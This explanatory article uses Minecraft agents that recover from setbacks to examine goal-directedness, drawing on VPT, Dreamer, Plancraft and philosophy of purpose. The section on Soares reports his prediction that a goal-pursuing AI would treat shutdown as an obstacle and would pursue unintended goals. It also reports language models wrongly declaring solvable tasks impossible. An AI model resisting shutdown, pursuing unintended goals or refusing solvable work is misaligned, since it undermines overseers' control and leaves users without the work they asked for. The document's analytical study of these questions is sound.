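# Recovery from Setbacks as a Test of Goal Pursuit in Minecraft Agents

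## Minecraft, its setbacks and the agents that play it

Minecraft is a video game in which the player explores a landscape of one-metre blocks, breaks them for materials and uses these to make tools and buildings. Mojang Studios released the full version in 2011, and since the mid-2010s AI researchers have used the game to test agents, which are programs that observe a situation, act, observe the result and act again. The computer generates a new world for each game, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a map. The more valuable items also take many steps to obtain, most of them in a fixed order.

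Many things can go wrong before a Minecraft player reaches a target, such as a pickaxe breaking or a monster killing the player a minute before the end. Some researchers, and some writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), study what an agent does after such an event because they take it as a sign of whether the agent pursues a goal at all. A *setback* here is an event during play that removes something the agent had already achieved or blocks its current route to the target. *Recovery* means still reaching the original target, by regaining the lost items or taking another route. An agent has *stalled* if it keeps acting but gets no closer, for example by repeating a failed action.

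### Survival mode and the chain to a diamond pickaxe

Of the game's several modes, survival mode is the relevant one here. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a mode in which players start from scratch and must gather or craft everything they use. A row of hearts on the screen shows the character's health, and a second row shows hunger. Creative mode has neither, and a player there has little to lose. According to *Spawning and Dying*, an article on the game's official site, a single-player game opens at dawn, at a fixed place that players call the world spawn point, and the character begins with an empty inventory.

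Getting diamonds from there takes a series of pickaxes. *Taking Inventory*, also on the official site, describes the pickaxe as often the first tool that people make, since stone and ores yield nothing useful without one. Stone needs at least a wooden pickaxe, iron ore at least a stone one, and diamond ore at least an iron one. The table follows the recipes in the beginner's guide on the Minecraft Wiki.

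| Item | Made or taken from | What the player needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A tree | Bare hands |
| Planks | 1 log gives 4 planks | Nothing more |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | Nothing more |
| Sticks | 2 planks give 4 sticks | Nothing more |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Cobblestone | Stone | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
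| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | Crafting table |
| Iron ore | Ore blocks, mostly underground | Stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | 1 iron ore, plus fuel | Furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Diamond | Ore blocks, deep underground | Iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | Crafting table |

A *prerequisite* is an item or condition that a player needs before they can obtain a later item. The crafting table is a prerequisite for the pickaxe. Players craft by arranging ingredients in a pattern on a grid, and the two-by-two grid that every character carries is too small for a pickaxe. A placed crafting table provides a three-by-three grid. It stays where it was placed, so a player who wanders off has to return to it or use four more planks to make another.

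Leaving fuel aside, the whole chain takes only three logs, eleven pieces of cobblestone, three pieces of iron ore and three diamonds. Most of the time goes into searching and digging between one item and the next. Baker and colleagues hired proficient players and timed them. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. Fewer than half of the players made a diamond pickaxe within the 20 minutes allowed, so the median time for it is known only to be more than 20 minutes. At the game's rate of 20 actions a second, that is more than 24,000 actions in a row.

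How far an accident sets a player back therefore depends on when it happens. A player who loses everything in the second minute loses a few planks, but by the nineteenth minute the loss may include an iron pickaxe, and the player then has to meet several prerequisites again before mining diamonds.

### How players lose ground

Tools in Minecraft wear out with use. According to AFK Gaming's *Minecraft Tools Guide*, a wooden pickaxe lasts for about 60 uses, a stone one for about 130, an iron one for about 250 and a diamond one for about 1,560. Each blow against a creature counts as two uses. A broken pickaxe is easy to replace near a forest but can be hard to replace at the bottom of a mine. Cobblestone may be plentiful there, but every pickaxe also needs sticks, which are made from wood, and trees grow on the surface. Unless players packed spare wood, they must usually climb out before they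 can craft a replacement.

Players also throw tools away by mistake. On a standard keyboard, the key for dropping the held item is next to the walking keys, and the Minecraft Wiki advises beginners to assign dropping to a different key. A dropped item lands two or three blocks away, and a player who notices can pick it up again by walking over it. According to The Global Gaming's *How Long Does It Take For Items To Despawn In Minecraft?*, the item disappears after five minutes, or immediately if it falls into fire or lava. The countdown pauses while the player is too far away for the game to keep that part of the world active.

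Death is the largest ordinary setback. The Minecraft Archive lists monsters, falls, drowning, lava, suffocation and starvation among the things that drain health, and the character dies when its health runs out. Death ends the game only in a special "hardcore" mode. Everything the character carried drops to the ground and, according to Sportskeeda, scatters in a circle around the spot. The character then reappears with nothing, beside the bed in which it last slept if that bed still stands, and otherwise near the world spawn point.

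The world does not reset when the player dies. A furnace built before the death is still there, and so are the contents of any chest. The player can recover by walking back to the place of death and collecting the scattered items, which is quick if the place is near and easy to find, but dangerous if whatever killed the character is still around. Or the player can go to the nearest tree and work through the chain again from the first log. The better choice depends on how far along the player was. A beginner who dies on the first day has so little to retrieve that the Minecraft Wiki treats starting over as a minor matter.

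Night makes death more likely. A full day in the game lasts 20 minutes of real time, and a new player has about 10 minutes before dark. Hostile *mobs* (the game's word for mobile creatures) then begin to appear in unlit places. Zombies and spiders attack at close range, skeletons shoot arrows from a distance, and creepers walk up quietly and explode, hurting the player and destroying nearby blocks. Most people need more than 20 minutes to get a diamond pickaxe, so a player who starts at dawn will normally have to survive at least one night first.

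A player can survive the night in several ways. Sleeping in a bed skips it, but making a bed requires wool from sheep. The player can also stay in a closed shelter or place torches, which keep mobs from appearing in the area they light. In an emergency, the player can dig a hole three blocks deep, cover the top and wait. All of these take time from the search for iron and diamonds. In the morning the surface becomes safer because zombies and skeletons burn in daylight.

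It is always dark underground. Diamonds lie at the lowest depths, where Baker and colleagues note that enemies and lava are both common. Lava sets an agent back the most because it kills the character quickly and destroys any items that fall into it. Caves can also trap a player without doing any harm. A character can jump one and a quarter blocks high, so it cannot jump out of a pit two blocks deep. A player who has blocks usually gets out by jumping, placing a block underfoot before landing, and repeating this to build a pillar. The alternative is to dig a staircase into the wall, which is slow in stone without a pickaxe.

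### Three kinds of agent

Every agent needs a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Researchers run the policy in *episodes*, each lasting from the start of a game to its reset. The reset comes after a fixed time or, in some experiments, as soon as the player dies. The kinds of agent differ mainly in where the policy comes from.

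Imitation-trained agents learn from recordings of people. Baker and colleagues wanted to use the enormous supply of Minecraft videos online, but such videos do not record which keys the player pressed. They therefore paid people to play while software logged every key and mouse movement, and trained one network on about 2,000 hours of this material to infer the player's actions from the frames before and after them. With that network they labelled about 70,000 hours of online video. A second network, the policy, then learned to predict each action $a_t$ from the frames $o_1, \dots, o_t$ up to that moment. Training minimised

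$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to what the human player did. No item and no score appears in it. Nor can anyone tell the resulting policy to fetch a diamond, since it takes past frames as its only input.

Agents trained by *reinforcement learning* improve through trial and error. The experimenter defines a *reward*, a number that the agent receives when certain things happen, and training shifts the policy towards actions that have led to more reward. Learning this way from scratch is hard in Minecraft. With the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and Baker and colleagues estimated that a policy acting at random has a one in $2^{60}$ chance of doing this. They therefore started reinforcement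 learning from their imitation-trained policy, so one agent can use both methods. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained their agent, Dreamer, without human recordings and with a simpler set of controls. Dreamer learns a model that predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and it trains its policy on imagined sequences of play from that model. Its main reward is one point for each of the twelve items from log to diamond, with each item counted once per episode.

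Reinforcement learning also needs a rule for weighing a reward now against a reward later. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, is the number below 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. From time $t$ onwards, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau},$$

where $r_{t+\tau}$ is the reward that arrives $\tau$ steps later. Hafner and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.997. That looks close to 1, but at 20 steps a second it bites quickly: a reward loses half its value in under 12 seconds of delay, and one that lies a minute away counts for less than 3 per cent. A diamond ten minutes off would count for practically nothing if it were the only reward. The points for planks, cobblestone and the rest give training something closer at hand.

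The third kind of agent plans with a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text. The model receives a written description of the situation (what the character carries, what is nearby, what has just failed) and writes out the next step or a short program, which a lower-level controller turns into movement. A *scaffold*, the hand-written program around both, feeds the model its observations, checks results and prompts it for new plans. Voyager, from 2023, is a well-known example. Hafner and colleagues point out that it gets about as far along the item chain as Dreamer, but relies on game-specific scripts for high-level actions. The language model in such an agent does not have to learn to hold down the attack key for three seconds. It has probably also learned the recipes from its training text, since people have written so much about the game. When the agent recovers from a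 setback, the recovery may therefore be due to the model, the controller or the scaffold.

### The question that recovery raises

An agent of any of these kinds might lose its pickaxe while searching for a diamond, make a new one and go on to find the diamond. This behavior might come from copied habits, a trained response to an empty inventory, or a scaffold instruction to make a new plan after every failure, even though it looks like determination to a person watching.

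Recovery from setbacks in Minecraft also bears on an argument about advanced AI. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. On this view, an agent that wanted only a diamond would still have a reason to stay alive and keep a working pickaxe. Researchers can watch for both behaviors in Minecraft without anyone getting hurt. Does recovery from a setback show that an agent pursues a goal? If an agent avoids death or replaces its tools, is that any evidence for instrumental convergence?

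## What recovery from a setback is taken to show

Although a goal can't be observed directly, people can observe whether an agent still reaches the same outcome after a setback. Psychologists and philosophers have treated this as a mark of goal pursuit since the nineteenth century. They look for *persistence* (returning to the target after a disturbance) and *variation of means* (reaching it by different routes as circumstances change). A Minecraft agent that loses its pickaxe, makes another and goes back to mining shows persistence. If it crafts the replacement in one game and fetches a spare from a chest in the next, it also shows variation of means.

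### Frogs, torpedoes and thermostats

In 1890 the American psychologist William James illustrated the idea with iron filings and Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card forever. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in his way, but when he meets a wall he climbs it. The filings reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block their one path, while Romeo can find another path to the same end. James took the choice of means to a future end as his criterion for whether a mind is present.

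Some of the experiments James drew on were, in effect, tests of recovery from a setback. When physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid away with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Two of James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, inferred that the frog's spinal cord was pursuing an end, because a mechanism that merely triggered the right leg could not have moved the left. James left open whether they were right. Doubts that a headless frog can have a purpose point to the main difficulty with the criterion, which is that fairly simple machinery can satisfy it.

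In the 1930s, Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, turned the criterion into a description of behavior. He called a rat's running purposive if the rat kept running until it reached the food and learned better ways of getting there.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended the idea to machines. They called behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, and made the idea more precise with *negative feedback*, in which the object corrects its course using signals from the goal that show how far off it is. A homing torpedo works this way, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition to reach.

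A simple case shows how feedback works. Suppose that a machine at position $x_t$ corrects a fraction $k$ of its distance from the goal $g$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(g - x_t).$$

Each step then multiplies the remaining error by $1-k$. If $k$ is between 0 and 1, the machine approaches its target smoothly. If $k$ is between 1 and 2, it overshoots but still converges on the target. If $k$ is above 2, each swing is wider than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues described such growing swings in a machine that chases a moving light, and compared them to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water while bringing it to their mouths. These systems have a goal in the feedback sense but fail to reach it. Similarly, an agent that fails to recover from a setback may have had a goal but lacked the skill to reach it.

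A thermostat fits this definition of purpose. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is back at the set temperature. It is persistent, but it can hardly vary its means, because it can only switch the heating on or off.

Replacing a broken pickaxe takes more than moving toward the target. An agent that breaks its last pickaxe three blocks from a diamond, with no spare wood, has to climb to the surface and find a tree. For several minutes, every useful step takes it further from the diamond, so a rule that only reduced that distance would leave it stuck against the stone. The agent could instead reduce the number of crafting steps left, but then something in the agent or its training has to supply the order of those steps.

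### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known account of goal-directed systems along these lines. He used the word *plasticity* for both varying the means to a goal and reaching it from different starting points. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates the account with the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and its muscles adjust how fast they release it until the level returns to normal. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) reports that Nagel did not consider the knee-jerk reflex goal-directed, because it lacks persistence.

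A marble in a bowl is a problem for this account. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if pushed away, so it has persistence and plasticity, yet nobody thinks it is pursuing anything. To address this, Nagel added a requirement that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. In the simple case, the marble fails this requirement because its displacement determines the force that pulls it back.

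Bedau answers with examples of pendulums. If a pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, two independent variables govern it. If it has a steel bob with a magnet underneath, two independent forces restore it to rest. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Nagel's later version required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the way the system is built. A steam engine with a speed governor meets this requirement, since it loses that balance when the governor is disconnected. But a marble also stops returning to the bottom of a bowl if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau concludes that no added complexity in the causes will separate real goal-directedness from the imitation. He thinks the missing element is value, because the marble's return to the bottom does no good to anyone or anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits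 the woodpecker.

It is hard to say how a new pickaxe benefits the program that crafts it. It does benefit the researchers who want the diamond, so on Bedau's view the goal-directed system might be the researchers together with their agent. Another option is to treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree. The marble has one way of moving and needs a bowl of the right shape. An agent that can replace a pickaxe in a forest, in a desert and at the bottom of a mine copes with much more varied disturbances, and each one it can handle makes it less like the marble.

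Even a wide range of recoveries does not establish which goal an agent is pursuing. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, objects that behavior heavily underdetermines the goal. An agent that replaces its pickaxe on the way to a diamond might be pursuing the diamond, the next item in the chain, or just a pickaxe, and it would recover the same way in each case. Okasha also points out that people drop or replace goals when an attempt fails. They still had a goal, so persistence is not necessary for having one.

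He proposes looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behavior, because appearances can mislead. The hunting spider *Portia*, for example, makes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, and seems to survey the ground before it sets out. Experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. A Minecraft agent's recovery could likewise come from reacting to the present situation or from copying human players.

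### Soares's argument from long tasks

The behavioral criterion has become important in the debate about AI risk because of an argument that links it to competence. By 2023 language models could write and converse well without seeming to want anything, and some people asked when those who had warned of goal-driven machines would change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He claimed that the models' lack of apparent wants was more or less the same fact as their weakness at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects.

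He argues that a plan with many steps will run into unforeseen obstacles, because the world is large and much of it is out of sight. This is plausible for making a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of items and takes place in an unfamiliar landscape. It is less true of long but uniform tasks, such as copying out a thousand pages, which require stamina more than new plans.

The next premise is that an agent can get past such obstacles reliably only if it keeps returning to the same target. An agent that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one. The premise doesn't require the agent to bring itself back to the target, since a person or a program could repeat the instruction after each setback.

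Soares says that an AI wants an outcome *in the behaviorist sense* if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. In an example he adapts from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

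This step is a definition, so no experiment could confirm or refute it, and Soares calls the connection almost tautological. A Minecraft agent that recovers broadly and reliably therefore wants things in the behaviorist sense, and the open question is what else is true of such an agent. Replacing one pickaxe is not enough to meet the definition, which uses the words "wide array" and "wide variety". Soares also treats wanting as a matter of degree, so a chess program that wins whatever its opponent plays already wants checkmate, within the limits of the board.

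His last claim, which he says he supports with even less argument than the rest, is that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but those people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Satisfying these wants used to go together with having descendants. Birth control made it clear that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. In Minecraft, training that rewards a diamond might similarly produce an agent that aims at things that usually went with diamonds, such as being deep underground with a good pickaxe. As long as the two went together, its recoveries would look the same as those of an agent that aims at diamonds, which is Okasha's point about underdetermination again. Soares then predicts that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down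 as one more obstacle.

### Answering a question and wanting the answer

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system can be very good at answering the question "what would achieve X?" without wanting X. For example, a language model running a Minecraft agent may give a sensible plan when told that the character needs a diamond and has just lost its pickaxe. The same model might do equally well if asked how to get rid of everything the character owns as fast as possible. In both cases the goal is set by the question, so whoever writes the question can change it.

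The counter-reply is that the model is only one part of the system that plays. A scaffold prompts the model again after every failure, always with the same target, and a controller carries out its answers. If the whole system gets the diamond from many starting points and despite many accidents, then it wants the diamond in the behaviorist sense, even if no part of it would on its own.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different systems. Soares's definition does not specify where in a system the target is located, so he can accept everything Christiano says about the model. But the location matters a great deal. If the target is a line of text in the scaffold, a researcher can replace "diamond" with "wool" and the whole system will look for sheep instead. If training has built the target into the network, there is no such line to edit, and the researcher may not know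 what the target is. Soares's worry about unintended targets is strongest in the second case, and watching an agent recover does not show which case applies.

Commenters on the essay also asked for falsifiable predictions, which is fair because the claim is nearly a tautology. If every success at a long task counts as wanting by definition, no success could count against the claim. The essay's title suggests a version with more content, in which success at long tasks *correlates* with wanting. Agents that get further along the item chain should then also recover from a greater range of setbacks, including ones they never met in training. An agent that found diamonds in most undisturbed games but stalled whenever an experimenter took away its pickaxe would be evidence against this. Such an agent is easy to imagine, since it might have learned to play so carefully that it rarely loses anything.

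A later reviewer, who voted against including the essay in a collection of the best posts of 2023, accepted its main point and called it obvious. The reviewer noted that investors complain that AI systems do not work hard at long projects on their own, while people worried about AI are relieved by the same fact. But the reviewer also listed ways behaviorist wanting could be harmless. A system could want to complete its task and want even more to act with integrity. Its developers could design the want so that it does not carry over to new situations in dangerous ways. Or people could avoid building systems that pursue long tasks without a human in the loop. The essay discusses none of these possibilities, and its definition of wanting allows all of them.

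### Repetition and justified giving up

Whether an agent keeps going after a setback does not by itself show whether it has recovered or failed. An agent that has lost its stone pickaxe and keeps hitting iron ore with its bare hand is persistent in the everyday sense, but it will never get anything from the ore that way. It has stalled, and it is not trying other means.

Repetition is sometimes necessary, however. An agent that tried something new halfway through the 60 blows that a log requires would never get any wood. To tell useful repetition from a stall, an observer has to know whether the action could still work. Variation can also mislead, because an agent that moves at random after losing its pickaxe will sometimes bump into a tree. A single lucky replacement is therefore weak evidence of what goal the agent is pursuing.

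Giving up is the right response when the target cannot be reached. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) is a set of problems that tests whether agents do this. It reproduces only Minecraft's crafting screen, with no landscape, monsters or tools to lose. The agent sees an inventory and a target, such as a green bed, and has 30 steps to move items onto the grid or smelt them. To make the bed, it must smelt a cactus into green dye and combine the dye with a white bed. The inventory also holds between 4 and 16 unrelated items.

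In 17 per cent of the problems the researchers removed key materials, so that no sequence of moves could produce the target. In some of the trials they gave the agents an extra action, `impossible`, which ends the attempt. It is the correct response to an unsolvable problem and counts as a failure on a solvable one. To score its use they took the F1 measure,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the agent's `impossible` verdicts that were correct and $R$ is the share of unsolvable problems that it identified. An agent has to be both careful and thorough to score well. The test used 117 problems, 20 of them unsolvable, so an agent that gave up on everything at once would have $P = 20/117$ and $R = 1$, for an F1 of about 0.29.

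Dagan and colleagues tested language models from several companies. The results below come from trials in which the models could also write out their thoughts and look up correct recipes. The last row shows a small model that the researchers trained further on 1,145 solutions from a hand-written planning program.

| Model | Solvable problems completed, no option to give up | Solvable problems completed, with the option | F1 for giving up |
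|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 67% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 27B | 52% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 12B | 29% | 25% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, trained on solutions | 41% | 41% | 0.00 |

Most of the models scored only a little better than an agent that always gives up. Llama 8B ended about 85 per cent of its attempts with `impossible`, although most of the problems had a solution, and its success rate fell by almost half. Only Llama 70B was much good at telling impossible problems from solvable ones, and it needed the recipes to do so. Without them, its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.45. That makes sense, because an agent that does not know what a green bed requires cannot tell that the task is impossible without cactus.

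The model trained on solutions had the opposite fault. It never gave up, so it used all 30 steps on every unsolvable problem. This persistence came from a gap in its training, since the solutions it learned from contained only moving and smelting, and it hardly used the other new actions either. Someone who saw only its attempts at unsolvable problems might call it determined.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the design is now of more interest than the scores. Plancraft also presents no setback in the strict sense, because the materials are missing from the start rather than lost along the way. In the full game, a player with enough time can recover from almost any loss, so giving up is justified mostly when time is short. An agent that loses its iron pickaxe one minute before the end of a 20-minute episode has no realistic chance of a diamond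 and can reasonably stop looking for one. If researchers record only whether each agent got its diamond, they cannot distinguish this agent from one that spent its last minute pointlessly hitting a wall.

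## Other explanations of the same recovery, and how to tell them apart

Suppose an agent has made a stone pickaxe and set out for iron ore in a cave. Before it reaches any, the experimenter deletes the pickaxe. The agent still has six cobblestone and two planks, and its crafting table is ten blocks behind it. It turns the planks into sticks, walks back to the table, crafts a second stone pickaxe, returns to the cave and mines the iron. At least four mechanisms could produce this sequence, and a screen recording might look the same for all of them.

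### Four ways to a second pickaxe

A *reactive policy* responds to the present situation without representing the target it is heading for. After the agent loses its stone pickaxe, its inventory looks much as it did a few minutes earlier, when it had cobblestone but had not yet made the pickaxe. The policy learned in training to turn planks into sticks in that situation, so it does so again. Once it has sticks and cobblestone and a table is nearby, it walks to the table and crafts another pickaxe. With the pickaxe in hand and a cave in front of it, it digs. Each step follows from what is on the screen at that moment, so the network doesn't have to represent iron before the ore comes into view, or register that anything went wrong.

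Losing a tool can itself trigger a habit copied from humans. People who break a pickaxe usually make another at once, and recordings of play contain many such moments, so an imitation-trained network can learn that the crafting screen tends to follow the disappearance of a pickaxe. The people in the recordings replaced the pickaxe because they wanted iron, diamonds or a house, but the network can repeat what they did without having any such goal.

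In an agent built on a language model, the recovery may come from a few lines of ordinary code. The scaffold might store a list of prerequisites and check it against the inventory before every mining command. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so if the inventory has none, the program puts "craft a stone pickaxe" ahead of "mine iron ore" and calls its crafting routine. In this case the programmer planned for the loss of a pickaxe, and the language model may have had no part in the recovery.

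An agent that plans towards its target represents the iron as an outcome and predicts what its actions would lead to. It predicts that hitting the ore by hand would yield nothing and that a stone pickaxe would work, so it looks for a way to get one and finds that it already has the materials. If a nearby chest held a spare pickaxe, the agent could compare the two routes and take the quicker one. Only this agent crafts the pickaxe because it predicts that the pickaxe will lead to iron.

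Real agents can mix these mechanisms, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a recovery. An imitation-trained policy may also be reactive, and a scaffold may both check the inventory and ask its model for a plan. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a paper on simulating everyday human behavior, notes that a person's action can likewise come from goal-directed control, habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behavior alone.

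### Measuring recovery against a fresh start

An agent that has just lost its pickaxe has fewer items and less time left than one that has not, so it would do worse even if the loss did not confuse it. Worse results in disturbed games than in undisturbed ones therefore don't by themselves show that the agent recovers poorly.

The control that matters most is a fresh start in the same state with the same time left. The experimenter saves the game just after deleting the pickaxe and plays on from that point many times. In half of these runs the agent keeps its memory of the game so far, and in the other half the same agent begins with its memory blank. The world, the agent's position, its health, the hour and the inventory are identical. The *recovery ratio* is then

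$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{loss},\ \text{state } s,\ \text{time } T \text{ left})}{P(\text{target} \mid \text{fresh start},\ \text{state } s,\ \text{time } T \text{ left})}.$$

In an invented example, an agent gets iron in 80 of 100 undisturbed 20-minute games, but in only 45 of 100 when the experimenter deletes its pickaxe after eight minutes. When the agent starts fresh from the same post-deletion states, with 12 minutes left, it gets iron in 50 of 100 games. The recovery ratio is therefore 45/50, or 0.90, so most of the drop came from the missing tool and the shorter time. Dividing 45 by 80 instead would give 0.56, which would make the deletion seem to disrupt the agent's pursuit of iron much more than it did.

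Even the remaining gap might be due to chance. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.90 is about 0.67 to 1.20. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same success rates, it would narrow to between 0.82 and 0.99, and only then would there be reasonable evidence that the loss itself did some harm.

The next table, also invented, shows why both success rates matter as well as their ratio.

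| Agent | Successes after the loss (of 100) | Successes from a fresh start (of 100) | Ratio | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 0.90 | The loss makes little difference |
| B | 10 | 50 | 0.20 | Its log lists the pickaxe as done, so it never makes another |
| C | 60 | 50 | 1.20 | It remembers where the trees are |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | It hardly ever gets iron from this state |

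A ratio near 1, with both success rates high, shows that the agent is competent from that state and that the loss did not disrupt it, but not how the agent recovers. A policy without memory has a ratio of exactly 1, apart from chance variation, because it chooses its actions from the present state $s$ regardless of what happened before. So an agent can get a perfect score even if it cannot know that it ever had a pickaxe. A copied habit, a thorough scaffold rule and a good planner can all come close to 1 too. For this one obstacle, any of the four would meet Soares's behaviorist criterion for wanting.

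Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a similar ratio. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it was given:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's score, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the score from random actions, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best score that an agent with the same abilities could get. The researchers estimate this best score by testing the model on each part of the task separately. A value of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Like the fresh start in the recovery ratio, the estimated best score helps separate what an agent can do from what it actually does.

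In the Falling Tower task, a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height. The model then reads that strong winds are making construction difficult and that it can stop or start over. In one published run, GPT-4 lost a tower of five blocks and stopped, saying that building might not be feasible in such wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, wrote that it was determined to finish, and then stacked all 15. The models' tendency to rebuild roughly matched their goal-directedness scores, except among the Gemini models. But a model that stops may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the message, so the task partly measures what the model believes about the wind. All the models tested are also well behind current ones.

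Everitt and colleagues point out that persistence is also hard to interpret because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. In another of their tasks, a model can measure a block as often as it likes before estimating its height, so a large number of measurements could reflect either deliberate effort or habit.

### Setbacks that split the mechanisms

An experimenter can tell the mechanisms apart only in situations where they lead to different actions. One option is a setback that never occurred in training. A worn-out pickaxe normally disappears. Suppose it stays in the agent's hand and looks intact, but no longer breaks anything. A reactive policy still receives an image of a pickaxe and an ore block, so it will probably keep hitting. Human recordings contain no examples of this to imitate. A scaffold that checks the inventory will find the pickaxe and move on to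 mining. A planner has the best chance, but only if it detects that its prediction was wrong and revises it. A planner with a fixed model of the game would keep predicting that the next blow will work.

The experimenter can also block the usual route by taking the agent's two planks along with the pickaxe and removing every tree within reach. The experimenter then leaves a spare stone pickaxe in a chest that the agent has already walked past. A planner that remembers the chest should fetch the spare, whereas a reactive policy will tend to look for trees. A policy copied from people might also open the chest, since players often keep spare tools in one, so fetching the spare is weaker evidence against the copying explanation.

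Researchers already run blocked-route tests on language-model agents outside games. In the benchmark *When Tools Fail* (2026), agents complete tasks by calling software tools. The test program picks a tool on the route an agent would prefer and makes it fail. The tool returns either an obvious error such as "404" or a wrong answer in the right format, which is comparable to the pickaxe that looks intact. Every model gets the same false response to the same task, so differences in recovery cannot come from differences in the faults.

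The experimenter can also change the target midway, for example by asking for wool instead of iron when the pickaxe disappears. An agent that plans towards its current target should then look for sheep instead of making another pickaxe. This test works only on agents that take a target as an input. A policy trained on one fixed reward doesn't, and neither does one that only predicts what a human would do next, so both will carry on as before. Carrying on doesn't prove they are reactive, since an agent could in principle plan towards a target that nobody can change.

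| Mechanism | Pickaxe looks intact but breaks nothing | No wood, but a spare in a chest | Iron becomes worthless | Target changes to wool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | Keeps hitting the ore | Looks for trees | Makes another pickaxe | Makes another pickaxe |
| Copied human habit | Keeps hitting, or acts erratically | Opens the chest if recorded players often did | Makes another pickaxe | Makes another pickaxe |
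| Scaffold rule | Keeps hitting, because the check finds a pickaxe | Repeats the crafting command unless the rule covers chests | Makes another unless the rule takes value into account | Looks for sheep only if the rule reads the target |
| Planning towards the target | Makes another once it revises its predictions | Fetches the spare | Does not replace the pickaxe | Looks for sheep |

These tendencies will have exceptions. A policy trained on enough variety may cope with a new setback because the setback resembles several old ones, and a poor planner may fail all four tests. A simpler check for a scaffold rule is to delete the rule and have the agent play the game again.

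### Making the iron worthless

The column on worthless iron comes from experiments on animals. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food or because training has tied the press to the sight of the lever. Their method, *outcome devaluation*, was to lower the value of the food after training and then check whether the rat still pressed. Dickinson later developed the method further with Bernard Balleine.

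*Investigating habits*, a review of this research, describes an early version of this test. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then pairs the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rat learns to dislike the food. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer produces food. If it still did, even a rat that began the test pressing purely out of habit could learn from each unpleasant result and would stop.

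Rats with moderate training press less after the devaluation, as if they knew what the lever produces and no longer wanted it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls an action goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of its consequences and the consequence is desirable at the moment of choice. After extensive training, rats in some experiments keep pressing despite the devaluation, which psychologists call a habit.

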